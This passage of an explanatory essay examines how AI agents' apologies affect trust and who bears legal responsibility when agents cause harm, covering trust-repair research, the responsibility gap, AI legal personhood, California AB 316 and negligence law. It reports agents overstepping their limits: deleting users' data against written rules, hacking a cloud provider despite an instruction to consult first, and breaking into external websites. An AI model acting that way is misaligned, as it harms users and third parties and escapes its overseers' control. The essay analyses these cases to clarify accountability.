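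It seems reasonable to doubt the ability of a robot that has just made three mistakes, so the result doesn't necessarily mean the apology failed. *When Robots Say No* (2025) also points out that the robot kept making errors, which may have left too little time for trust to recover between them.

Studies of single errors also give mixed results. Esterwood and Robert reviewed seven earlier studies of robots' apologies. Three found that apologies repaired trust, three found no effect, and one found that they made things worse. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), they suggest that people's responses may vary because people differ in how much of a mind they think a robot has.

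How well trust recovers also depends on whether the failure was an error or a choice. In *Trust violations due to error or choice*, participants in a simulated military mission followed a partner that was supposed to warn them of danger but didn't. If the partner explained that it had failed to detect the threat, trust recovered in every respect. If it explained that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk, participants regained confidence in its ability but not in its good will or integrity. Whether the partner was a robot or a virtual human made no difference.

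Agents' confessions often describe a failure as if it were a choice. The PocketOS agent's statement "I violated every principle I was given" sounds like a decision to break the rules, whereas "the summary left out your instruction" sounds like a technical fault. Both sentences could describe the same deletion, but the first would probably do more lasting damage to a user's opinion of the product, whichever was more accurate.

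### When the machine breaks its promise

A machine's promise can raise trust at first. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites an experiment by Karli and colleagues in which a robot's promise to improve raised trust more than a simple explanation did.

In *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023) ran an online study with a robot whose words and movements repeatedly contradicted each other. When the robot failed again after apologizing, participants lost significantly more trust if it had promised to do better than if it had given only a general apology. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) treats this result as a warning against overcommitting.

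It is less clear whether a broken promise does more harm than silence. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe the Nesset experiment as showing that it does, but Nesset and colleagues report a comparison with a general apology, not with silence. Whether a broken promise does more harm than an apology isn't settled either. In Esterwood and Robert's experiment, the promising robot must also have broken its word, since it went on making mistakes, yet its promises ended up working about as well as apologies.

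A vendor still has little reason to let an agent write "It won't happen again". The hypothetical agent with 600 risky tasks a month would very probably break that promise within a month. Its user could then complain about the false assurance as well as the second deletion.

### Stated trust and actual use

Someone who says they trust a chatbot again may still stop using it, and questionnaires can't show this. Two experiments on customer-service chatbots suggest that the difference between what people say and what they do matters.

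In *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, Konopka and Wiesche (2025) had 357 people deal with a chatbot in a simulated online shop. The chatbot either misunderstood a request or failed to understand it at all. Apologising, explaining how it had read the request, and offering alternative options each raised trust compared with no attempt at repair, but asking the customer to help find the error did not. Overall, the humanlike responses did no better or worse than the technical ones.

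Their next experiment, with 261 people, also measured whether participants kept using the chatbot. According to TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*, the humanlike and technical responses again restored stated trust about equally, but the technical ones led to significantly more continued use, a difference that a questionnaire alone would not have shown. The technical responses included buttons for choosing among options, so some participants may have continued because the buttons made it easy, not because they trusted the system more.

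Robot researchers have occasionally measured behaviour too. *When Robots Say No* cites an experiment in which the timing of a robot's attempt to repair trust affected how many people followed it out of a building in a simulated emergency.

More use benefits a shop but not always the user. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) distinguishes people who distrust a reliable system from people who trust an unreliable one too much. An apology that restores trust helps the first group and harms the second. If the apology from Yue's agent had persuaded her to reconnect it with the same permissions, that would have counted as a success in a trust-repair study.

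An apology would be a good reason to trust an agent again if it reliably predicted what the agent did next. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, without human participants, using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The researchers told two copies of the same model how the last round had gone, let each send an apology of up to 30 words, and recorded their next choices.

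Mistral Large 3 apologised after its opponent had taken advantage of it, then continued to defect even when the opponent cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both sides had cooperated. In a second experiment, a model could accept a larger penalty for itself to reduce its opponent's. After one side had defected, apologies backed by this compensation were followed by mutual cooperation with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with Claude or Mistral. A game with penalty points is very different from managing a mailbox, but if the meaning of an apology varies this much between models, users can't learn from one product how to interpret another's apologies.

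### Whom people blame

Experiments on service robots mostly suggest that customers blame the company rather than the machine. But philosophers have a theory of how blame can be misplaced, and a company might benefit if customers directed their anger at software that apologizes.

Meyer, Schwede and colleagues (2023), in *Users taking the blame?*, ran two experiments in which a robot communicated a medical diagnosis or recommended a medical product. When the service failed, participants tended to blame the firm. An earlier study by Leo and Huh, which they cite, found that people hold the firm more responsible and the robot less when a robot fails, and do the reverse when a human employee fails. Belanche and colleagues had similar results and also found that people consider robots' failures more permanent than people's, perhaps because they think the firm programmed the fault in. Jörling and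 colleagues, however, found that people were more inclined to blame themselves for bad results from a service robot and to credit others for good ones.

Users of language models also seem reluctant to hold the software responsible. Ashktorab and colleagues asked 162 people how much chatbots control and are responsible for what they do. The average answer was 2.53 on a seven-point scale. In explaining their answers, about 39% said that a chatbot is just code, and 31% pointed to the people who make or use it. The participants were giving general opinions and hadn't just lost anything.

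Blame can still shift from the company to the customer. Meyer and colleagues found that participants took more of the responsibility themselves when a human employee solved the problem. A robot designed to seem warm strengthened this effect, but its warmth made no difference when the problem stayed unsolved. The researchers recommend warm robots to service companies, partly because customers who feel responsible are more likely to come back. Customers might not like learning that the robot's warmth and the employee's help had made them feel responsible for the company's failure.

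None of these experiments shows directly whether a machine's apology reduces blame for the company behind it; the closest evidence is about how apologies affect people's opinion of the machine. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study with 37 people, reports that participants thought AI agents more intelligent and likeable when the agents accepted blame and apologised sincerely than when they blamed others. Kim and Song's *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* tested 193 people on a stock-market scenario. According to Ashktorab and colleagues' summary, a humanlike agent regained more trust by blaming itself, while a machinelike one did better by blaming outside causes.

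So a vendor with a humanlike product has a commercial reason to let it write that everything was its own fault. Even without that admission, the vendor may face less anger than if a person had made the error. In an experiment with 250 people, Qin, Zhou and Zhong (*Why human mistakes hurt more?*) found that errors by humans provoked stronger negative emotions than errors by AI, whether minor or severe.

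The real incidents don't suggest that a confession protects the companies. Yue blamed herself, and Crane used his agent's confession in his complaint against the companies that supplied the software and hosting. But both are technically experienced, and a less experienced user might react differently.

### Should products apologise?

Magnus and colleagues think designers should be wary of chatbots that readily produce convincing apologies, because these encourage users to imagine someone who is sorry and has decided to do better. They mention the more drastic proposal that chatbots avoid the word "I", which would also remove most apologies. They also argue that designers have their own reasons to be clear about who is responsible for errors, including compliance with regulations. A plain error report would avoid the problem by stating what went wrong without expressing remorse.

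There is also a reasonable case for having machines apologize. People are used to apologies, and Magnus and colleagues accept that apologies would be informative if they corresponded to real errors. It can also seem rude for a product to destroy an afternoon's work and respond with only a status code.

Tabatabaei and colleagues found evidence that acknowledging an error helps. They had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot arm that sometimes froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper too loosely to pick a piece up. After an error, the robot either carried on as if nothing had happened, apologised vaguely and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing, or named the error, apologised and corrected any misplaced or missed piece. Participants rated both apologising robots higher for trust and intelligence than the one that carried on, especially after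 wrong placements and failed grasps.

But the robot apologised every time it acknowledged an error. The experiment therefore supports telling people about errors, but does not show whether saying "I apologise" adds anything.

The chatbot study by Ashktorab and colleagues has a similar limit, because every response began with an apology. Participants read about a fictional user, Alice, whose chatbot had given her a wrong booking time, an invented source or stereotyped career advice. They then compared replies two at a time. Each reply corrected the error and offered a bare "I'm sorry", an apology with an explanation, or an apology with sympathy. Across 1,326 choices, participants liked the explanation most and the bare apology least. About half of those who chose the explanation said they valued knowing why the error had occurred.

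For the stereotyped career advice, however, participants preferred sympathy, and some thought an explanation about biased training data sounded like an excuse. For the invented source, no reply had a statistically clear lead. Of those who chose the bare apology, 61% liked it for being short, so a long and contrite message will irritate some users.

The shop experiments by Konopka and Wiesche bear more directly on the dispute because they compared apologies with technical explanations. Stated trust recovered about equally well with either, and the technical responses led to more use. On this evidence, a vendor loses little by dropping the apology if it explains the error, but would lose something by saying nothing. A brief "sorry" does no obvious harm, though a promise is harder to defend.

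All this comes from tasks in which very little was at stake.

| Experiment | What the machine got wrong | What the participant could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Esterwood and Robert, warehouse | Fetched the wrong box | One point, or nothing if they rejected the box |
| Tabatabaei and colleagues | Froze, misplaced a puzzle piece or failed to pick one up | A little time |
| Ashktorab and colleagues | Misinformed or stereotyped a fictional user | Nothing |
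| Konopka and Wiesche | Misread a request in a simulated shop | Nothing outside the simulation |

In the chatbot study, Alice was satisfied with the correction every time. People who have lost real data, like PocketOS's customers, may feel more insulted by an apology than people who have lost a point in a game, or they may want an apology more. Either way, they need to know what is missing and whether they can get it back.

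Compensation also matters more after a real loss. An apology that preserves a customer's goodwill after a bad restaurant booking may do very little for someone with a hotel bill to pay. Ashktorab and colleagues cite research in which an apology with an explanation did more for trust than compensation alone, although compensation gave more immediate satisfaction. Magnus and colleagues cite a study of service robots by Min Kyung Lee and others, in which people who took a practical view of the service responded better to compensation, while those who saw it as a relationship responded better to an apology.

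For Maya, a useful report might read: "The agent moved 3,140 messages to trash at 14:02 without your approval. You can restore them until 4 January. The agent can still delete mail." The harness should take these facts from the action log and the mail provider, since the model could get them wrong. The vendor could put "Sorry" at the top, but the warning that the agent can still delete mail is the part most likely to prevent another deletion.

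## Can the agent itself be responsible, or can no one be?

When a company's robot fails, customers mostly blame the company. Some philosophers think this blame will often be undeserved, because a machine that learns can do harm that no person could have foreseen or prevented. If the machine doesn't deserve blame either, nobody does. Defendants can use the same idea to excuse themselves by blaming the AI.

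### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from ordinary machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, its operator is responsible for what it does. If its brakes suddenly fail, the operator is not, because he didn't have enough control over it. A machine that keeps learning is harder to place, since its behaviour depends partly on what it has learned after leaving the factory. The argument then goes roughly like this:

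1. It is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they could control it and foresee how it would behave.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict its future behaviour.
3. So it isn't fair to blame them for what it does.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
5. So when the machine does harm, there may be no one whom it is fair to blame.

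Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose one of them does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less its choices are those of its designers. The officer who sent it could take the blame, but would then sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). And nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

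Danaher had made a related argument in 2016. People who suffer a serious wrong usually want a wrongdoer punished, and they will still want this when a robot caused the harm. If neither the robot nor anyone behind it deserves punishment, there is a "retribution gap" between what people demand and what anyone deserves. People may then find a scapegoat or lose faith in the courts. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the underlying objection "no appropriate subject of punishment". The worry is much more pressing for a death than for a deleted mailbox, where most people would be satisfied with getting their data back.

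Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think this debate treats several problems as one. They distinguish four responsibility gaps and say Matthias described only the first.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took care, and Tomas still lost the flat |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to understand and explain their own conduct | Maya can't tell Tomas why his message went |
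| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain a decision to citizens | A council's agent rejects a housing application, and no official knows why |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duties and act on them | Each team at the vendor assumes that another team tests deletions |

The distinction is useful because different measures close different gaps. A complete action log would help Maya explain what happened, but it wouldn't make anyone more blameworthy. A rule about who tests deletions might prevent the next incident even if nobody was to blame for this one.

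### Unpredictable actions, predictable rates

The second step of the argument is weaker for today's AI agents than for the machines Matthias had in mind. Those machines learn while in use, but the weights of a commercial agent's model normally stay fixed after release, and only the text it receives changes. The developer can therefore run the same model through thousands of test tasks before anyone buys it. These tests can show roughly how often the agent deletes things it shouldn't, though they can't predict what it will do in Maya's mailbox on a given day.

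Suppose an agent wrongly deletes mail in one session out of 10,000. If Maya runs 200 sessions a year, she has about a 2% chance of at least one wrong deletion, and could reasonably be surprised if one happens. A vendor with 100,000 customers like her should expect about 2,000 wrong deletions a year. The vendor can't claim the harm was unforeseeable, even though it doesn't know which customers will be affected.

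Control doesn't require prediction either. A dog's owner can't predict what the dog will chase, but can keep it on a lead. At PocketOS, nobody predicted that a coding agent would use a token it found in an unrelated file, but the damage wouldn't have happened if the token had lacked permission to delete storage.

The argument is still somewhat persuasive for behaviour that testing never revealed. Developers could once have made it about agents that break into other people's computers, but this is harder now that AI companies' own disclosures have made such incidents easier to foresee. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that several companies have disclosed cases in which their agents went beyond instructions and hacked external websites.

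### Blame for taking the risk

A drunk driver may have little control over the car at the moment of the crash, but people still blame the driver for deciding to drive. The same reasoning applies to someone who deploys an unpredictable agent. Even if they could not control what it did, they chose to take the risk.

Maya gave her agent a vague instruction and the power to delete messages from other people, when she could have let it only archive them. She didn't choose to destroy Tomas's offer, but she exposed him to that risk without asking him. It seems fair to blame her for this, though how much depends on what she knew. If she had read about Summer Yue's inbox and granted the same permissions anyway, she had a warning that Yue did not. If the vendor had falsely told her that every deletion would wait for her approval, she deserves hardly any blame, and the vendor deserves a great deal.

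This reply has two limits. The first is that Maya would have been just as careless if the agent had deleted only newsletters, so she deserves blame for the risk she took, which may look small beside what Tomas lost. Philosophers call this problem moral luck, and it also arises without AI, as when two drivers are equally reckless but only one hits somebody.

The other limit is that some risks are reasonable to take. In the Singapore working group's invented case, Alice told her agent to check with her before any high-impact step, but it hacked into a cloud provider to book her a class. If she and the companies took all reasonable care, nobody took an unreasonable risk. This isn't obviously a problem, since people accept that a tree can fall on a car without anyone deserving blame. The agent's case feels different because its written reasoning included the point that it ought to consult Alice.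 That reads like a decision to do wrong, but if the model can't deserve blame, that reading is mistaken and the event is closer to the tree falling.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person who takes a prestigious office could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does, even if that agreement is their only connection to its actions. A vendor could do something similar by naming an executive who must explain every serious incident and resign after the worst ones.

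This would usefully make the executive answerable, but it wouldn't show that the executive did anything wrong. Consent reduces the unfairness Sparrow objects to but doesn't remove it. A vendor can't get the same result by adding a clause to its terms in which the user accepts responsibility for everything the agent does. In the exchange Champagne and Tonkens describe, the person takes on the burden in return for social standing, whereas Maya gets a tidier mailbox and has probably not read the clause.

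### Sharing the blame, or dropping it on the nearest person

Sparrow considers the candidates one at a time and rejects each. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, objects that responsibility in a military hierarchy is spread along the chain of command, so several people can each be responsible for their own part in what a weapon does.

The PocketOS deletion supports this reply quite well. Crane left a powerful token where an agent could find it. Railway accepted a deletion without confirmation and made it hard to see what a token could do. Cursor relied on a written rule that the model could break, and Anthropic's model guessed when it should have checked. Nobody has to explain how a neural network works to identify these contributions. Whether each amounts to fault depends on the ordinary question of what a careful person or company would have done.

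Sharing responsibility, however, brings back the problem of "many hands". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who was responsible for what.

In practice, blame often falls on whoever was closest rather than being shared evenly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator who had only limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. On flight 447, the autopilot switched off when ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had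 rarely practised.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 fits the pattern. Software was driving the Uber test car that hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software had failed to recognise her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was in control. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was plainly at fault, but someone at fault can still be in Elish's crumple zone if they carry more of the blame than their share of control would justify.

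Approval prompts could do the same to users of AI agents. If prompts appear too often for anyone to read, a user worn down by harmless ones may approve the one that wipes the database. The log will then show that a human approved it, so the prompts mainly protect the vendor.

The concept also fits Yue, who blamed herself although she had not designed the software that treated "STOP OPENCLAW" as ordinary conversation.

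### Is a gap in blame harmful?

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but doubt that they matter much. Peter Königs argues that people who worry about these gaps need to explain why it is so bad if nobody deserves blame for a harm. Danaher goes further in later work, suggesting that a gap can sometimes be welcome, for instance when a machine takes over a tragic choice that would haunt any person who had to make it.

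For most damage by AI agents, this relaxed view seems right about blame but wrong about the other meanings of responsibility. Tomas doesn't need to know that someone is a bad person. He wants an explanation and reimbursement for three weeks of hotel bills, and neither depends on blame. The case for strict liability also starts from the idea that compensation doesn't have to depend on blame.

A gap in blame becomes harmful when people take it to mean that nobody has to do anything more about the damage. If a vendor could answer every complaint by pointing out that nobody could have predicted the agent's behaviour, it would have less reason to test the next version, and more damage would follow.

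### Why no one can sue an agent

Even if nobody behind the agent is to blame, Tomas can't recover damages from the agent itself. It has no legal personality, so it can't owe him a duty of care, and it has no money to pay him.

It would also be hard to say what he was suing. The agent that deleted his message was a model, a harness and a session's worth of text. The same model was running in thousands of other sessions at the time, and the vendor may have replaced it by the time of the trial. It isn't obvious that any part of the agent would remain the same defendant from the wrong to the judgment, as a person or company does.

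Some legislatures have ruled out any change. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising artificial intelligence as a legal person.

### The case for giving agents a legal status

Legal personality has never required a mind. Companies have it, and New Zealand's Whanganui River has had it since 2017. The law can also allow a debt to be recovered from a thing without treating that thing as a full person. In maritime law, a claimant can sue a ship, have a court seize it, and take payment from its sale, even if the owner is overseas. So even if software can't think or feel, the law could give it either status, and whether it should depends on how useful that would be.

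The American law professor Lawrence Solum examined this question in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* in 1992. He imagined a trust, in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit. At first a human trustee takes advice from a program. Later the program does nearly everything and the human only signs. Eventually someone setting up a trust asks why the trust needs a human at all. One objection is that a program couldn't compensate the beneficiaries if it mismanaged their money. Solum answered that the program could be insured, much as human trustees are.

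The European Parliament took up a similar idea in its February 2017 resolution on robotics. It asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. The resolution also covered compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

Holding the agent itself liable would make claims simpler for victims. Tomas would not have to prove which of the training, the harness or Maya's wording caused his loss. He would claim against the agent, its fund or insurer would pay, and the companies could argue among themselves over who should top up the fund. This would help most when there is nobody else to pursue, such as when an anonymous user starts an open-source agent and disappears.

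More recent proposals would give AI systems only some of the rights or duties of a legal person. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting future systems that have their own goals make contracts, own property and bring certain claims. This is partly to deter them from attacking people, since a system that can earn and keep things has something to lose. By contrast, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the law could place duties on AI agents without granting them any rights or legal personality, which would give developers a standard to build towards. Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American company law might already allow software to run a limited liability company with no human members, so no new statute may be needed.

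### Shields and missing deterrence

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that electronic persons could become liability shields. If a vendor set up each of its agents as a separate person with $50,000, and one of them destroyed records worth $2 million, the victims would recover 2.5% of their loss and the vendor would keep its profits. Owners can abuse limited companies in the same way, but courts have had a long time to develop remedies and sometimes make the owners pay.

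A legislature could require each agent to carry $5 million of insurance. The victims would then recover everything, but they would recover just as much if the vendor held the policy, so the agent's legal personality adds nothing to their compensation. Even with the vanished user, there is no need to make the agent a legal person, because hosting companies could refuse to run agents without proof of insurance.

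More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the European Parliament's idea in 2018. In 2019, an expert group advising the Commission concluded that the law could attribute harm caused by such systems to existing persons or bodies. In October 2020, the Parliament itself recommended new liability rules and saw no need for AI systems to have legal personality.

The other objection is that an AI agent can't be deterred. A fine changes a company's conduct because its owners and managers would rather keep the money. An AI agent doesn't spend money on itself. If its owner has to refill the fund after every fine, the fine may well work, but only by deterring the owner, whom a court could have fined directly. Deleting the agent achieves little while the developer has copies. Telling the agent in its prompt that breaches lead to fines might reduce breaches somewhat, but any user can do that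 today without a change in the law.

Salib and Goldstein would reply that they are writing about systems with lasting goals, which could value property as a means to those goals. This is a fair answer for such systems, but it does not help with an agent whose only record of a fine would be a line in its memory file. The case for giving legal personality to agents as vendors now sell them is weak, and there is a real risk that doing so would protect the wrong people.

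### California bars the "AI did it" defence

*Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which warned that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concluded that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Businesses ignored the conclusion, and some have since tried to take advantage of the premise by blaming their systems. Air Canada argued unsuccessfully before a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The law firm Baker Botts says that some AI developers have likewise tried to argue that the system, not the company, caused the harm.

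*California AB 316* (2025) removes that argument. It added a section to the state's Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026, under which a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section defines AI as a machine-based system, with any level of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. This definition is broad enough to include an agent.

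The three verbs cover most of the chain, including the developer, a vendor that adapts someone else's model, and a user like Maya. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) did not include the word "modified" when Assembly Member Krell introduced it that January. Hosting companies are less clearly covered. If a customer sued Railway over a deletion by the customer's own coding agent, Railway could say that it had not developed, modified or used that agent.

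The original bill also lacked the final part of the section, which preserves a defendant's other defences. The California Legislature (2025) explains in its analysis that Senate amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on defences and evidence. If Tomas sued the vendor in California, the enacted text would sort its arguments like this:

| The vendor's argument | Under the section |
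|---|---|
| The agent deleted the message on its own initiative | Barred |
| The landlord had already chosen someone else, so the deletion made no difference | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| No careful vendor could have foreseen this kind of deletion | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
| Maya switched off the approval setting and ignored a warning | Allowed, as evidence of another person's fault |

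The first argument and the third are similar. A defendant can't argue that "the agent acted autonomously" but apparently can argue that "the agent acted so strangely that nobody could have anticipated it", so a good lawyer will choose the latter. That argument needs evidence, however. The vendor would have to address its own test results, earlier complaints and published incidents, and a vendor that expected 2,000 wrong deletions a year would have trouble arguing that one of them was unforeseeable.

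A defendant may also point to the fault of "any other person or entity". This presumably excludes the agent, because otherwise a defendant could get around the bar on the defence by asking, for example, that the software be assigned 90% of the blame.

Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. The section creates no new claim and doesn't make anyone strictly liable, so Tomas must still prove negligence or another basis for liability, and a court could still refuse to compensate a purely financial loss. If Alice's case came before a Californian court, she could not use the responsibility gap as an excuse by saying that the agent did it. She could still argue that she had taken reasonable care, and she might win.

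### The FTC chairman and the hammer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has no equivalent statute, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, takes a similar view. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he was asked about an OpenAI agent that had broken into an Australian government website. According to *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026), he replied that as long as he is chairman, he would continue to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", including the idea that they "break loose" or have wills and desires of their own. He compared agents to a hammer and said the man who wields it "ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

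Ferguson also gave a factual reason. In many of these incidents, he said, companies announced that agents had escaped their control, but audit trails later showed that the agents had followed someone's instructions. This may be true of some incidents, but not of PocketOS, where nobody had asked the agent to delete anything and its written rules prohibited it. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) makes a better argument from the same case: the agent broke its instructions but never exceeded the access that people had given it. Those people made the damage possible, even if nobody asked for it.

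The hammer comparison is also awkward for anyone who wants to hold AI companies to account, because a hammer's manufacturer is usually not to blame for what its user does with it. Ferguson's record suggests that he takes this implication seriously. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. According to Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*, the agency set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, following the reasoning in his dissent, and noted that almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses.

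But Rytr concerned customers who might deliberately misuse a tool. Yue and Crane did not want the deletions, and a hammer that struck things its owner had not aimed at would be defective. So neither the dissent nor the hammer analogy settles what their vendors owed them.

The FTC can act on Ferguson's remarks under its existing powers against unfair and deceptive business practices, though, as Brinsa points out, the remarks are not law and no court has to follow them. On 30 September an FTC spokesperson confirmed to the Associated Press that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. A private claimant would want largely the same records.

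Refusing to treat agents as independent actors works less well for laws that depend on intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee in the same week that hacking laws are poorly equipped for agents, even though agents' actions are not independent of their creators. Alice intended to book a class, but her agent broke into a server. The agent is not a person, so its "intention" doesn't count. Treating it as a mere tool therefore leaves a prosecutor with nobody who intended the break-in.

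## When must the user pay for what the agent did to others?

The user of an AI agent is like the person who wields Ferguson's hammer, and is usually the easiest party for a victim to find. Tomas, for example, knows whose mailbox he wrote to but not who trained the model that deleted his message.

Whether Maya has to pay depends on how the law connects the agent's act to her. A court could compare the agent to a representative who signs for her, an employee, or a piece of equipment. The choice matters most when the agent did something she had told it not to do.

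### Representatives and contracts

In American law, an agent must be a person. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law that many courts follow, agency arises when one person agrees to have another act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Software can't consent, and the Restatement's commentary classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. It treats a program's malfunction like that of any other instrument, even if nobody anticipated it.

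Courts can still apply agency law by analogy, and the most useful rule here is apparent authority. Suppose a shop privately tells its buyer never to order more than £1,000 of stock, and the buyer orders £1,500. The shop has to pay if the way it presented the buyer led the supplier to reasonably believe the order was authorised. A supplier who gets the same order from the shop's AI agent has much the same reason to rely on it.

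American laws on automated contracts predate language models that can place orders. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person it would bind, but doesn't specify when it is.

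If Maya's agent orders 500 key safes instead of 5, she will probably have to pay for them or persuade the supplier to take them back. She would have a better case if the supplier knew, or must have known, that the order was a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and Singapore's highest court had to decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake. The judges looked at what that side's programmer knew when writing the program. That test works for a program with fixed rules, but nobody decides in advance which orders a language model will place.

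Contract law may help Tomas. His message accepted an offer, and in English law an acceptance by email probably takes effect when it reaches the recipient's mailbox, even if nobody reads it. If the offer was firm, he may already have had a contract with the landlord, and deleting the message would not undo it. But letting agents normally make offers subject to a signed tenancy agreement, and if this offer was, he had no contract to enforce.

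### Employees who break orders

In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had ordered its drivers not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver pulled across the path of a rival bus and overturned it. The company had to pay because he was doing the job it employed him to do, though in a way it had prohibited. An employer isn't vicariously liable if the employee was pursuing business of their own, but it usually is if the employee just broke a rule about how to do the work. Otherwise, employers could avoid liability by issuing a long list of prohibitions.

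This rule would be severe on users if applied to AI agents, because almost everything an agent does would count as part of the job, except perhaps when an attacker has hijacked it. Alice's agent, for example, had no business of its own to pursue when it broke into the cloud provider's servers to book her a class.

However, English law doesn't apply the rule to software. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that vicarious liability makes one person answer for a liability that another person already has, and the agent has none for Alice to answer for.

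A business that employs a careful assistant, and trains and supervises them properly, still pays when the assistant makes a careless mistake on the job. Oddly, if it replaces the assistant with an AI agent and takes the same care, it may owe nothing for the same mistake. Businesses usually aren't vicariously liable for independent contractors either, and a defender of the current law could argue that an agent is more like a service bought from outside. But unlike an agent, a contractor has their own assets or insurance for the victim to claim against.

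### Tools that break orders

If the agent is a tool, the user is liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. A driver whose well-serviced brakes suddenly fail, for example, hasn't been negligent. If the agent disobeyed an order, that order is evidence that the user tried to prevent the harm, so the disobedience can help the user in a way that an employee's disobedience can't help an employer.

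The order also shows that the user saw the danger, since Alice presumably told her agent to check with her because she thought it might do something drastic. The dispute would then be about whether a written instruction was enough. Voria and colleagues found that coding agents often break written instructions. A court wouldn't expect Alice to read such research, but it might expect a business to know that these instructions sometimes fail, especially if the vendor warns about this in its documentation and offers an approval setting that the harness enforces.

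An apology from the agent can make the user's position worse. Suppose Maya's agent had deleted messages without permission in March and written "It won't happen again", and Maya had left its access unchanged. If it then deleted Tomas's message in April, she could hardly call that deletion unforeseeable. She would be in a similar position to the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone, and a court would probably not accept the agent's assurance as a precaution.

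### What reasonable care could include

American judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. English courts weigh similar factors without using a formula.

In the earlier example, Maya runs 200 sessions a year, with about a 2% chance of a wrong deletion over the year. If a wrong deletion typically costs someone £2,000, the expected loss is £40 a year. Letting the agent archive messages but not delete them costs almost nothing, so failing to do this looks careless. Spending two minutes a session checking every proposed action would take nearly seven hours a year, or about £133 at £20 an hour. The formula wouldn't require this, even if checking caught every mistake. But if the agent also handled tenants' deposits and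 a mistake could cost £100,000, the expected loss would be £2,000 a year and Maya should check.

Maya doesn't know the true failure rate, and a court would judge her by what a reasonable person in her position would have thought. It would probably look at several of her decisions.

| Decision | A careful user | Evidence of carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the agent | Tries it on a copy of the data and reads its known limitations | Picks an experimental product for work that affects other people |
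| Instructing it | Says what it must leave alone | "Clear out what you don't need" |
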